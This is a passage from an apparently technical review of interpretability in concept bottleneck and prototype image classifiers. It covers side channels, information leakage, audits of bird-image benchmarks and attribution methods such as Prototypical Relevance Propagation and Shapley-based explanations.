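The final predictor receives these mixtures instead of the scores. Suppose two photographs both score 0.8 for "striped chest". In the first, the vectors are (0.9, 0.2) for present and (−0.5, 0.6) for absent, so the mixture is (0.62, 0.28). In the second, they are (0.3, 0.9) and (−0.4, 0.1), so the mixture is (0.16, 0.74). The final predictor can use this difference to tell species apart. Setting the score to 1 passes on the "present" vector alone, but that vector still depends on the photograph. CEM also has no separate opaque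 term, like the −2.0 above, that a display could show.

Marcou and colleagues compared CEM with a strict bottleneck model that rounds each score to yes or no, so that the scores cannot carry extra information. Their own model, Res-SCBM, adds 20 unnamed values to the concepts.

| Accuracy (%) | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
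| Strict bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| CEM | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

The opaque channel adds at most about 2 points with the full concept lists, but 17 to 24 with the short ones. On AwA2 with nine concepts, CEM and Res-SCBM also score almost 16 points higher than the linear layer did with perfect concept labels, so a good deal of their accuracy comes from information outside those labels. Smaller gaps in the table are harder to interpret, because even the ordinary network, which uses no concepts, differs in accuracy on CUB by 4 points between the two versions.

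### Measuring the use of the side channel

Debot and Marra propose to run every input twice, once normally and once with the side channel's values z replaced by a fixed value z̄, such as their average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of n inputs for which the prediction stays the same:

$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(c,z) = \hat{y}(c,\bar{z})\bigr]$$

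A score of 100 per cent means that the side channel never changed an answer. For 1,000 test images, Debot and Marra state a 95 per cent margin of 2 points, but the inequality they use gives about 4.3 points either way.

SIS measures only whether predictions change, regardless of how much each path contributed. In the sparrow example, replacing the side channel's −2.0 with an average of zero would change the prediction, so the case would count as dependent on the side channel. If the side channel had contributed +2.0 instead, the prediction would be Savannah sparrow either way, and the case would count as independent even though the side channel contributed more to the total than the concepts did.

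Debot and Marra measured SIS for five designs, including CEM, on two data sets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with concepts such as "blond hair". In MNIST-Addition, the model adds two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even those whose design would have let them compute the MNIST-Addition sum from the concepts alone.

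A model may need its side channel even when no concepts are missing. A linear final layer is easy to read, but it cannot represent a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present". The side channel can supply a value for each of the two combinations that satisfy the rule, and the layer then adds these values up. Using a simple final layer can therefore make the model rely more on the opaque channel. On MNIST-Addition, designs with this limitation were either very accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

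### Training a model to use it less

To remedy this, Debot and Marra add a penalty on the difference between the two runs to the usual training loss. On CelebA, the penalty reduced the accuracy of a model with a linear final layer only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent. Many of the largest weights for predicting "young" had belonged to unnamed values, but with the penalty they belonged to concepts such as "gray hair". The loss of accuracy depends on the task, as the failures on MNIST-Addition show.

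*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses random removal, which switches off the whole side channel in some training steps so that the model has to predict from the concepts alone. Debot and Marra tried a version of this on CelebA. It raised SIS as long as accuracy did not suffer, but by less than their penalty did, probably because random removal trains the model to predict without the side channel but does not discourage it from using the channel when it is available.

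Kalampalikis and colleagues also restrict the structure of their model, CREAM. An expert specifies which concepts may influence one another and which classes each concept may influence, and the design cuts all other connections. For example, the expert can mark two concepts as mutually exclusive. These restrictions make the concept part follow the intended reasoning, but they do not limit what the side channel carries, so CREAM also needs random removal. Kalampalikis and colleagues report that, with its side channel limited in this way, CREAM reaches competitive accuracy while the concepts remain important to its predictions.

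In 2023, Renos Zabounidis and colleagues studied orthogonality penalties and related methods, which push the side channel to carry only information that the concepts lack. Debot and Marra object that this does not limit how much the model uses the channel. For example, if the concepts don't include the shape of the tail, a side channel that encodes it satisfies the penalty and can still determine every prediction. They also argue that such a penalty can substantially reduce accuracy when a simple final layer needs the side channel to supply combinations of concepts. They support these points with constructed examples rather than accuracy measurements, but the first point follows from what the penalty rewards.

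### Correcting concepts while the side channel stays fixed

In PCBM-h, correcting a concept shifts the total by as much as in a plain bottleneck model, whatever the opaque path contributes. In the sparrow example, raising "striped chest" from +0.7 to +1.0 adds 0.6, which brings the total to −0.2, so the model still predicts Le Conte's. Raising "white throat" to +1.0 as well brings the total to +0.4 and changes the prediction. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested such a model on several data sets. The opaque correction slightly improved average performance and did not significantly change how steeply performance rose as users corrected concepts.

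Deleting a concept from the whole model works less reliably. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ten tests in which one class always appeared with a particular concept during training, such as tables with dogs, but without it in the test photographs. They deleted that concept's weight for the class and rescaled the others. Accuracy rose from 65.6 to 75.0 per cent in the concepts-only model but only from 65.7 to 71.3 per cent in PCBM-h, probably because the opaque correction still responded to the deleted concept. But when 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning chose which concepts to delete in a similar set of tests, the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 points for the concepts-only model and 9.4 for PCBM-h.

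Corrections can have almost no effect when a model does not simply add the two paths. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged Res-SCBM's side channel from 20 to 500 unnamed values, accuracy on the 22-concept version of CUB hardly changed however many concepts they corrected. They fixed this by also training the model to predict well with all concepts set to their true values. As a further safeguard, Res-SCBM learns how the unnamed values vary with the concepts and shifts them when a user corrects a concept. With the standard 20 values and the extra training, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 68.2 to more than 90 per cent.

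Results are mixed on how well CEM responds to concept corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that supplying true concept values improved accuracy on CUB less for CEM than for a plain bottleneck model. CEM responded well when Marcou and colleagues trained it with random corrections to a quarter of the concepts. On the short list of CUB concepts, it did slightly better than Res-SCBM once every concept was correct, but worse after only a few corrections.

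Most users will correct only a few concepts, and a few corrections can do harm. Suppose an encoder often misses stripes in shade, and the side channel has learned to compensate. If a user corrects the stripe score, the stripes count twice, which may favour the wrong striped species. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in models with 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders and recorded the average loss, the measure of error that training minimises.

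Without special training, the loss was 0.0198 higher after all 50 corrections than before the first. Training the model to predict well when all concepts are correct, as Marcou and colleagues did, made the final loss slightly lower than the starting loss. But the loss still rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2 per cent of the orders of correction. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for each additional correction that increases the loss, which reduced this share to 51.4 per cent. Accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent throughout.

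These percentages make the harm seem worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful however small the rise. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. Harm was greater when the concepts explained less of the task, which is also when a side channel is most useful. Verghese and colleagues also prove that the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed in a 2026 defence of leakage do not guarantee that corrections help.

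### What a user can still conclude

The concept scores can be as accurate as those of a strict bottleneck model. In Marcou and colleagues' tests with short concept lists, the average AUC for predicting concepts on CUB was 97.5 per cent for Res-SCBM and 97.0 per cent for the strict model. On AwA2 it was 99.1 per cent for both. A user can therefore trust "striped chest: present" about as much as in a strict model, but can't assume that the stripes are the reason for the answer.

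In PCBM-h, the user can check the reason for a prediction if the display includes the opaque term. The concepts in the sparrow example can contribute at most 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 4.5 points in either direction, so correcting them could reverse the prediction if the opaque term contributed −2.0, but not if it contributed −5.0. When the weights depend on the input, as in Sawada and Nakamura's design, the contributions still add up exactly, but they apply only to the photograph being classified.

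CEM has no such sum, so the user has to change a score and rerun the final predictor. This shows how the change affects the prediction for that photograph, with the other vectors held fixed. Replacing the side channel with a fixed value gives a broader check in any of these designs. If the answer stays the same, the concepts were enough to produce it, although the model's confidence may still come largely from the opaque path. A missing or deleted concept does not prove that the model ignores the property, since the side channel may carry it without a label.

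## Where concept models get their accuracy: audits on bird images

A plain concept bottleneck model has no side channel, but its accuracy can still come from something other than its named concepts. Unlike a side channel, this is not visible in the model's design. Its concept scores may carry extra information about the answer, a problem called leakage. They may also lack grounding, as when a model computes "black wings" from the shape of the head. Two audits from autumn 2026 tested for both problems.

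### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a concept score reveals about the answer with what the true concept label reveals. In the version that the second audit uses, the leakage of one concept is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(c,y)}{H(y)} - \frac{I(c^*,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here y is the answer, c the model's score and c* the true label. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the concept. It is one bit for two equally likely answers and two bits for four. The mutual information I(c, y) is the average number of bits by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty. Leakage is the share of the initial uncertainty that the score removes beyond what the true label would remove.

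Suppose a data set contains two equally common species, both with black wings, and a model always gives one species a score of 0.9 for "black wings" and the other 0.7:

| | Species A | Species B | Information about the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Model's score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 bit |
| Rounded score | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The leakage is 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the highest possible value. A user reads both scores as "black wings present", but the final layer can separate the species perfectly by checking whether the score exceeds 0.8. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the leaked bit. In CUB, whose 200 species are about equally common, H(y) is roughly 7.6 bits, so one leaked bit would make the leakage only 0.13.

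Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, a clinician who corrects the grade also changes that information, and the recommendation may change for no medical reason.

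According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), researchers first found leakage in jointly trained models and later in sequentially trained ones, whose encoder never learns from the answer. The final layer in a sequential model can still use small differences between scores if they help it predict the answer.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that unrounded scores add to rounded ones. This definition also gives one bit in the example, but under it, rounded scores cannot leak. The results on CUB show that rounded scores can still contain a lot of information about the species that did not come from the named features.

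### What CUB's concept labels can support

In the first audit, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues compared two sets of labels for the 112 concepts that most studies use. The class-level labels, which Koh and colleagues made by majority vote, are the same for every photograph of a species. The image-level labels record what one worker saw in each photograph.

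The two sets of labels agree on about 82 per cent of photograph-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels workers were certain about removes almost half of the pairs but raises agreement only to 84 per cent. Some disagreements arise because a part of the bird is hidden in the photograph. In nearly two thirds of all disagreements, however, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent, for example because only a minority of the species' photographs show it.

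Concept models trained on class-level labels match those labels about 95 per cent of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy well above 82 per cent is possible only if a model predicts what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. This is plausible, but 82 per cent is not a strict limit, because workers' mistakes also lower the agreement between their labels and the class-level ones. A model that saw every feature correctly might match the class-level labels more often than the workers did.

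The researchers then trained classifiers to name the species from the true image-level labels alone. The best reached 37.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing and more than 70 per cent for widely used concept models. Class-level labels would make this test meaningless, because each species has a unique combination of the 112 values, so a lookup table would identify every bird. This explains how the linear layer in Marcou and colleagues' experiment could reach 100 per cent.

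Saralajew and colleagues treat 37 per cent as a reference point, not a ceiling. The labels contain errors, and their yes-or-no format omits the degrees of colour and shape visible in a photograph. A model that used its concepts exactly as intended could therefore exceed 37 per cent, although nobody knows by how much.

### Probing CEM and a plain bottleneck model

To find out where the extra accuracy comes from, Saralajew and colleagues fitted probes that predict the species from a trained model's concept scores alone. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, it probably uses information from outside the scores. They tested a jointly trained bottleneck model and CEM, which passes a vector for each concept to its final layer.

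| Model | Training labels | Model's accuracy (%) | Probe on scores (%) | Probe on rounded scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Plain bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| CEM | Image-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Plain bottleneck | Image-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |

CEM is 7 points more accurate than the probe with class-level labels and 15 points more accurate with image-level labels. A second probe, on CEM's concept vectors, recovers nearly all of the difference, so the information the first probe lacks is in those vectors, which users don't see.

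The plain model has a gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels even though it has no path around its scores, probably because its final layer was trained jointly with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards. Up to half of CEM's 7-point gap could have a similar cause. CEM's 15-point gap is much stronger evidence that information bypasses the scores, since the plain model's gap in that setting is only 1 point.

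The last column is the most relevant to whether rounding cures leakage. Rounded scores from the plain model give 52 per cent accuracy after training on image-level labels and 68 per cent after training on class-level labels. Both are far above the 37.5 per cent that the true image-level labels give. Rounding removes fine differences between scores, but the pattern of yes-or-no values can still identify the species.

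### Restricting the evidence to small patches

Most concepts in CUB describe one part of the bird, but each concept score in an ordinary model can depend on the whole photograph. Saralajew and colleagues therefore replaced the encoder with BagNet, a network in which every feature depends on one small square of the image. In their test model, each concept has its own feature vectors, one for each place in the image. The concept's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of these vectors and a learned vector for the concept. They trained the model using only the class-level concept labels, then used a probe to measure how much information about the species the scores contained.

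| Encoder | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy of probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, concept accuracy fell by 5 points and species accuracy by 29. Much of the information about species in the ResNet's scores is therefore not needed to predict the concepts reasonably well. The 33-pixel patches still preserve well over half of the species accuracy, so for them Saralajew and colleagues go too far in saying that most of this information comes from beyond a local patch. Small patches also lose legitimate evidence about shape and pattern, and the two encoders may differ in more than the image area they use.

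The 42.8 per cent is close to the reference of 37.5 per cent, and Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores now carry about as much information as the annotations. But the two figures are based on different labels. When the researchers trained the same BagNet model on image-level labels, the probe reached only 25.2 per cent.

Training on the species as well as the concepts recovered some of the lost accuracy. The probe's accuracy on BagNet-33 rose from 43 to 55 per cent, while concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 per cent. Since the encoder's patches stayed the same size, this is direct evidence that joint training can turn concept scores into species scores.

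The audit also examined the length of the feature vector, since a long vector can raise many concept scores at once. In a standard bottleneck model, scaling the feature and concept vectors to length 1 cut species accuracy from 40 to 3 per cent but barely changed concept accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues infer that the length carries information about the species. But the length cannot be essential, because the ResNet version of their test model also ignores it, and a probe on that model's scores reached 65 per cent accuracy even when all concepts shared the same feature vectors.

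### Whether a score depends on the right part

A BagNet score comes from a known patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could compare the patch's position with CUB's body-part annotations without an attribution method. They counted a location as correct if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the annotated part, in images 224 pixels wide.

| Part named by the concept | Correct, class-level training (%) | Correct, image-level training (%) |
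|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With class-level labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is highly distinctive, and a model that recognises the species from it can infer all of that species' class-level labels. Image-level labels vary between photographs of the same species, which makes this shortcut less useful. Small patches limit the image area that determines a score, but the labels influence which patch the model uses. Tails and legs remained difficult with both kinds of labels, possibly because they are small.

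In another test, the researchers blurred the part that a concept names and measured how far the concept's score fell. BagNet's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.08 when they blurred a random area. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.14.

Blurring the named part lowered CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.034, and blurring an unrelated part lowered them by 0.031. Yet blurring the named part changed CEM's predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, and a user who compared the concept scores before and after would see almost nothing to explain the change. The two models' drops are not directly comparable, because a probability close to 1 can stay there even when the evidence for it weakens, but that would not explain why blurring the right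 part lowered CEM's scores hardly more than blurring a wrong one.

Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections by users, but their results suggest why such corrections might fail. A user who inspects a wing and corrects its score may be changing a number that the final layer uses as evidence about the head.

### Two remedies for leakage

Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a remedy in 2022 that starts from hard concept scores, which the model rounds to yes or no before they reach the final layer. Soft scores keep their intermediate values. Hard scores usually lower accuracy, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes two additions that make up for this. The first is an autoregressive structure, in which the model predicts concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions. For example, after predicting black wings, it can raise the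 probability of a black back. When a user corrects one concept, the model updates the others by sampling. The second addition is a side channel that also carries only hard values. A later design, the stochastic concept bottleneck model, avoids the slow sequence of predictions by learning the dependencies between concepts as one joint distribution.

According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the side channel makes the model somewhat less interpretable and corrections less effective, and even hard scores can leak information through concepts that are irrelevant to the task.

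Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead keep soft scores and penalise any information in them beyond the label. Ordinary training requires a score to predict its concept but does not forbid it from containing anything else. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the reverse requirement, that the label should predict the score. In the basic case, this adds a simple term to the training loss:

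$$\gamma \sum_j \bigl(z_j - \mu(c^*_j)\bigr)^2$$

Here z is the score before it is converted into a probability, and μ is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the example with two black-winged species, the penalty would pull both scores towards the same value. A larger γ strengthens this pull.

To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the concept list and measured how much information the scores still contained about them. On Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images, an ordinary bottleneck model's scores removed 18 per cent of the uncertainty about the withheld attributes that help with the task. With the strongest penalty, the figure was zero. The penalty had much less effect on photographs, where the figure fell from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent on CUB. The difference on CUB is not much larger than the variation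 between training runs.

The strongest penalty lowered accuracy from 100 to 30 per cent on Shapes3D and from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent on CUB, while concept accuracy barely changed. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss is not a defect, because the model has stopped using information that its concepts do not express. That describes the Shapes3D result fairly, but the model is still worse for a user who needs accurate predictions.

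### CBM-Bench

In the second audit, *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (November 2026) trained six supervised concept models three times each on CUB and on two data sets with labelled object parts. PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and their version of Pascal-Part has 89 concepts for 20 classes. All the models used a ResNet-50 encoder.

| Model | Scores | CUB (%) | PartImageNet (%) | Pascal-Part (%) |
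|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 73 | 77 | 89 |
| Plain bottleneck | Soft | 70 | 71 | 80 |
| CEM | Soft | 73 | 75 | 81 |
| Minimal bottleneck | Soft | 74 | 72 | 83 |
| Autoregressive | Hard | 72 | 9 | 58 |
| Stochastic (two versions) | Hard | 73, 73 | 10, 10 | 70, 52 |

Alshami and colleagues also measured leakage with the formula above, averaged over all concepts. The hard models had almost no leakage on any data set. The soft models leaked more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced the leakage on PartImageNet but made little difference on CUB.

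The near-zero leakage of hard models on CUB is consistent with the first audit. The leakage formula compares each concept score with the class-level label. A model that recognised the species from the bird's head and then assigned that species' concept labels would match these labels exactly. Its leakage would be zero, even though its scores for wings and tails would not be based on those parts of the image.

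The hard models also scored higher on purity, another of the benchmark's measures, which is high when each true concept corresponds closely to one predicted concept and much less closely to any other. Another test deleted a model's concepts one by one, starting with the most useful for each class. Most models quickly lost their accuracy, but CEM did not. The area under its accuracy curve on CUB was 0.47, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for the other five, so its evidence is spread widely over its concept vectors.

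SUB, a benchmark of synthetic bird images, tests grounding more directly by replacing one attribute that a species normally has with another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 per cent of the images, and correctly reported the old one as absent in 50 to 61 per cent. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. The models had apparently learned which concepts go together in each species and filled in the usual combination. Some of the errors may also arise because the synthetic images differ from the training photographs.

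Rounding did not clearly help on this test. The hard models detected 31 to 34 per cent of the new attributes, and CEM detected 33 per cent. Hard scores can therefore prevent leakage, as the formula defines it, without improving grounding.

Alshami and colleagues also tested five models that discover their own concepts, including DN-CBM and CFM. For each concept, they took the 15 images that activated it most and checked whether the highlighted regions formed several visually distinct groups. On everyday photographs from the MS COCO collection, 33 per cent of CFM's concepts and 62 per cent of DN-CBM's did. A single name, however well chosen, may therefore be misleading for many of these concepts.

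In a study with 45 participants, this measure correlated at 0.51 with human judgments of whether a concept had several meanings, compared with 0.18 for an older measure based on written descriptions. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the reported p-values, 0.023 and 0.002, are consistent with roughly 20 data points for the first correlation and 300 for the second.

### Hard and soft scores on PartImageNet

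Hard and soft models differ so sharply in accuracy on PartImageNet because its concepts carry little information about the classes. "Quadruped head" and "quadruped tail", for example, apply to many kinds of animal. Even a classifier given the true labels for all 40 concepts reaches only about 12 per cent accuracy, so the hard models' 9 to 10 per cent is close to the best possible with these concepts alone.

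The plain soft model reached 71 per cent. It has no side channel, so nearly 60 points of its accuracy must come from information that the 40 scores contain and the labels do not. Its concept accuracy was 99 per cent, so checking only concept accuracy would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

The minimal bottleneck model, which should prevent leakage, reached 72 per cent. Alshami and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.3, which was evidently too low for this data set. The weight needs tuning, and a designer who tunes it for accuracy will tend to choose a value that permits leakage.

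*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested leakage by shuffling the concept labels before training, which made them meaningless. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing after this change. Hard models stayed at or near that level on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a stochastic one reached 5 per cent on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1 per cent. The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with correct ones. Its accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers replaced its scores with the true concept values, which should have helped if the final layer used the concepts as named.

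### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the usual aim of eliminating leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every property a task will require. Without leakage, an incomplete list limits the model's accuracy, and few people would use a model that gets most answers wrong.

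He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the extra information covers what the concepts lack for predicting the answer. Localisation means that the information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting that concept, so a correction doesn't destroy the rest. To encourage this, he adds a loss that, like that of Marcou and colleagues, measures the error when all concepts are correct.

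His main example is a model for CUB with only 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values. With the additional loss, it reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained bottleneck model with no unnamed values. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7 and 93.9 per cent respectively. The leaky model was also more accurate when averaged over increasing numbers of concept corrections, partly because it started higher.

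Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two bottleneck models that differ only in their random starting values. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model uses its concepts much as the strict one does, and that critics who call it less interpretable should specify a measure that could prove them wrong.

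Comparing the weights gives weaker evidence than it seems, because five large weights can matter less than 500 small ones. For example, 500 contributions of 0.02 add up to 10. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unnamed values decide the answer for at least a quarter of the photographs. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score would measure this reliance more directly.

His more practical argument is stronger. If the concept list is incomplete, a strict model offers at best the same partial explanation as a leaky one, with much lower accuracy. This favours a leaky model whenever accuracy matters and the user knows that the explanation is partial. The argument does not apply to the user of a plain soft model, who sees 40 correct concepts on PartImageNet and has no indication that most of the accuracy does not come from them.

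His two conditions restrict where information sits in the representation, but they don't address grounding, which is where in the photograph that information comes from. A "wing colour" score that depends entirely on the head could therefore satisfy both. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but argue that designers must first find out where the additional accuracy comes from.

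### How much the audits settle

The evidence for leakage is strongest on PartImageNet, where the true concepts support 12 per cent accuracy and a soft model with no path around the concepts reaches 71 per cent. CUB is harder to interpret because its labels are so noisy. The gap between 37.5 per cent and the usual 70 or more combines annotation errors, legitimate visual detail and recognition of the species by other means, and the first audit cannot separate these exactly. Species recognition very likely plays a substantial part, however, because the patch experiment, the use of the head for other parts and the swapped attributes all support this explanation.

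Much of the problem on CUB comes from how researchers prepared the labels, so it can be partly corrected. Image-level training improved the location of body and wing concepts without any change to the model. Better labels might also raise accuracy, so the audits do not show that concept models in general must choose between grounding and accuracy.

Neither audit measured what happens when people correct these models. Alshami and colleagues combine leakage, purity and a localisation measure into an "intervention risk", which is higher for soft models, but they call it a heuristic. Parisini and colleagues report that their leakage scores strongly predict how models respond to corrections. But those corrections use the data set's labels, and a person looking at one photograph may disagree with a class-level label almost a fifth of the time.

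Saralajew and colleagues recommend that researchers report a probe's accuracy on the concept scores, the accuracy achievable with the true concepts and, where possible, the results of an occlusion or localisation test. Without these results, a difference of a few points on CUB, such as 70 versus 74 per cent in CBM-Bench, is weak evidence that one model uses its concepts better than another.

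## Using post-hoc attribution to explain prototype and concept scores

Saralajew and colleagues could locate the evidence for a concept because each BagNet feature depends on one small square of the image. Most prototype and concept models use an ordinary encoder, so a user who reads a score of 0.9 for "striped chest" cannot see which pixels produced it. One remedy is to split the explanation into two steps. The transparent layer shows how much each prototype or concept contributed to the answer, and a post-hoc method then traces one of those scores back through the encoder to the image:

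$$\hat{y} = \sum_k w_k\,s_k(x), \qquad s_k(x) \;\longrightarrow\; A_1(s_k),\ A_2(s_k),\ \dots$$

Here s_k is the score of prototype or concept k, w_k is its weight, and A_i(s_k) is the estimated contribution of pixel i to that score. The sum on the left is exact, but the step on the right is an estimate with the usual weaknesses of post-hoc methods. However, the score it explains already belongs to a named concept or a pictured prototype.

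### Why ProtoPNet's heat maps mislead

ProtoPNet's own heat maps are enlarged 7 × 7 similarity grids, which can mislead because each cell usually depends on much more than the matching part of the photograph. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated each cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. In most of the encoders used for ProtoPNet and its successors, the average receptive field is the entire image. The smallest average, for VGG-19, is about 70 per cent of the image. A rectangle around the highest 5 per cent of the map may therefore enclose a bird's head even though the score also depended on the branch and the sky. Smooth interpolation also makes the grid's 49 values look like a separate score for every pixel.

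*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves that the highlighted position can also be wrong, using a two-layer network. The input is a 3 × 3 pixel image, all zero except for a 1 in the top-left corner. The first layer moves every value one place down and one place right, so the 1 lands in the centre. The second layer does the same but keeps only every other position, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid with the 1 in the bottom-right cell. Enlarging this grid highlights the bottom right of the image, where every pixel is zero.

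Trained encoders are unlikely to shift everything so neatly. The example proves that the maps can be wrong, but only experiments can show how wrong they are in practice.

### Prototypical Relevance Propagation

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, replace the enlarged grid with Prototypical Relevance Propagation, or PRP. It adapts an older post-hoc method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among the units that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. For a prototype with a similarity score of 5, PRP works as follows:

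1. It assigns all 5 points to the cell that matched the prototype best. The other 48 cells get nothing, because ProtoPNet uses only the highest similarity.
2. It divides the 5 points among the numbers in that cell's vector, giving more to those closer to the prototype's. Each share is proportional to 1/d, where d is the squared difference. If there were only two numbers, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04, they would receive 4 points and 1 point.
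3. It passes the points back through the encoder. A unit that supplied 30 per cent of another unit's positive input receives 30 per cent of that unit's points. The points that reach the pixels form the map.

The rule in the second step is a convention, not something the network computes. A number close to zero in both vectors counts as an excellent match and receives a large share, even if it has little to do with what the two pictures have in common.

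Gautam and colleagues tested PRP on traffic signs after adding an artefact to stop signs, a yellow square resembling a sticky note. When every stop sign in the training set had the square, ProtoPNet recognised all the test stop signs with a square but only 6.5 per cent of those without one. ProtoPNet's own heat maps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes had learned part of the square. Removing both reduced accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6 per cent, which seemed to confirm this. But after the researchers retrained the final layer on the other eight prototypes, accuracy on these signs rose to 88.8 per cent, while accuracy on signs without the square stayed at 38.2 per cent. The other prototypes evidently also responded to the square.

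In a second version, only half of the training stop signs had the square. ProtoPNet's heat maps again linked two prototypes to the square, but pruning them left accuracy on signs with the square at 100 per cent. The PRP maps showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square, seven of them strongly. The pruning result is weaker evidence against the heat maps than in the first version, because this network also recognised 94.6 per cent of the signs without the square and so did not need it.

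The researchers also looked at an artefact that nobody had planted, the photographer's watermark on about 15 to 20 per cent of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's map covered a broad area containing both grass and text, while the PRP map was concentrated on the text. In this one example, ProtoPNet's coarser map could not show whether the prototype was responding to the grass, the text or both.

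In a broader test, Gautam and colleagues started with an image of random pixels and restored the real pixels in the order given by a map. The faster the prototype's similarity rises, the better the map has identified the pixels that matter. On 50 stop-sign images, PRP did better than ProtoPNet's maps, with and without the square. The test also showed that two prototypes scored highly even on random noise.

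### ProtoPFaith and the Shapley axioms

Wolf and colleagues call an explanation method faithful if it satisfies six axioms. They show that ProtoPNet's explanations violate four of them:

| Axiom | Requirement | Violation in ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The contributions add up to the change in the output | The map's values do not add up to the distance |
| Dummy | A pixel with no effect gets zero | The enlarged grid can highlight such pixels |
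| Sensitivity | A pixel whose change alters the output does not get zero | The 5 per cent cut-off discards such pixels |
| Linearity | The explanation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the explanations | A logarithm separates the distances from the final layer |
| Implementation invariance | Models with identical outputs get identical explanations | None shown |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable pixels get equal values | None shown |

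Their alternative, ProtoPFaith, computes Shapley values, which satisfy all six. Each pixel's value ψ is its contribution to the squared distance between the photograph and one prototype:

$$\sum_i \psi_i = d^2(\text{photograph}) - d^2(\text{blank image})$$

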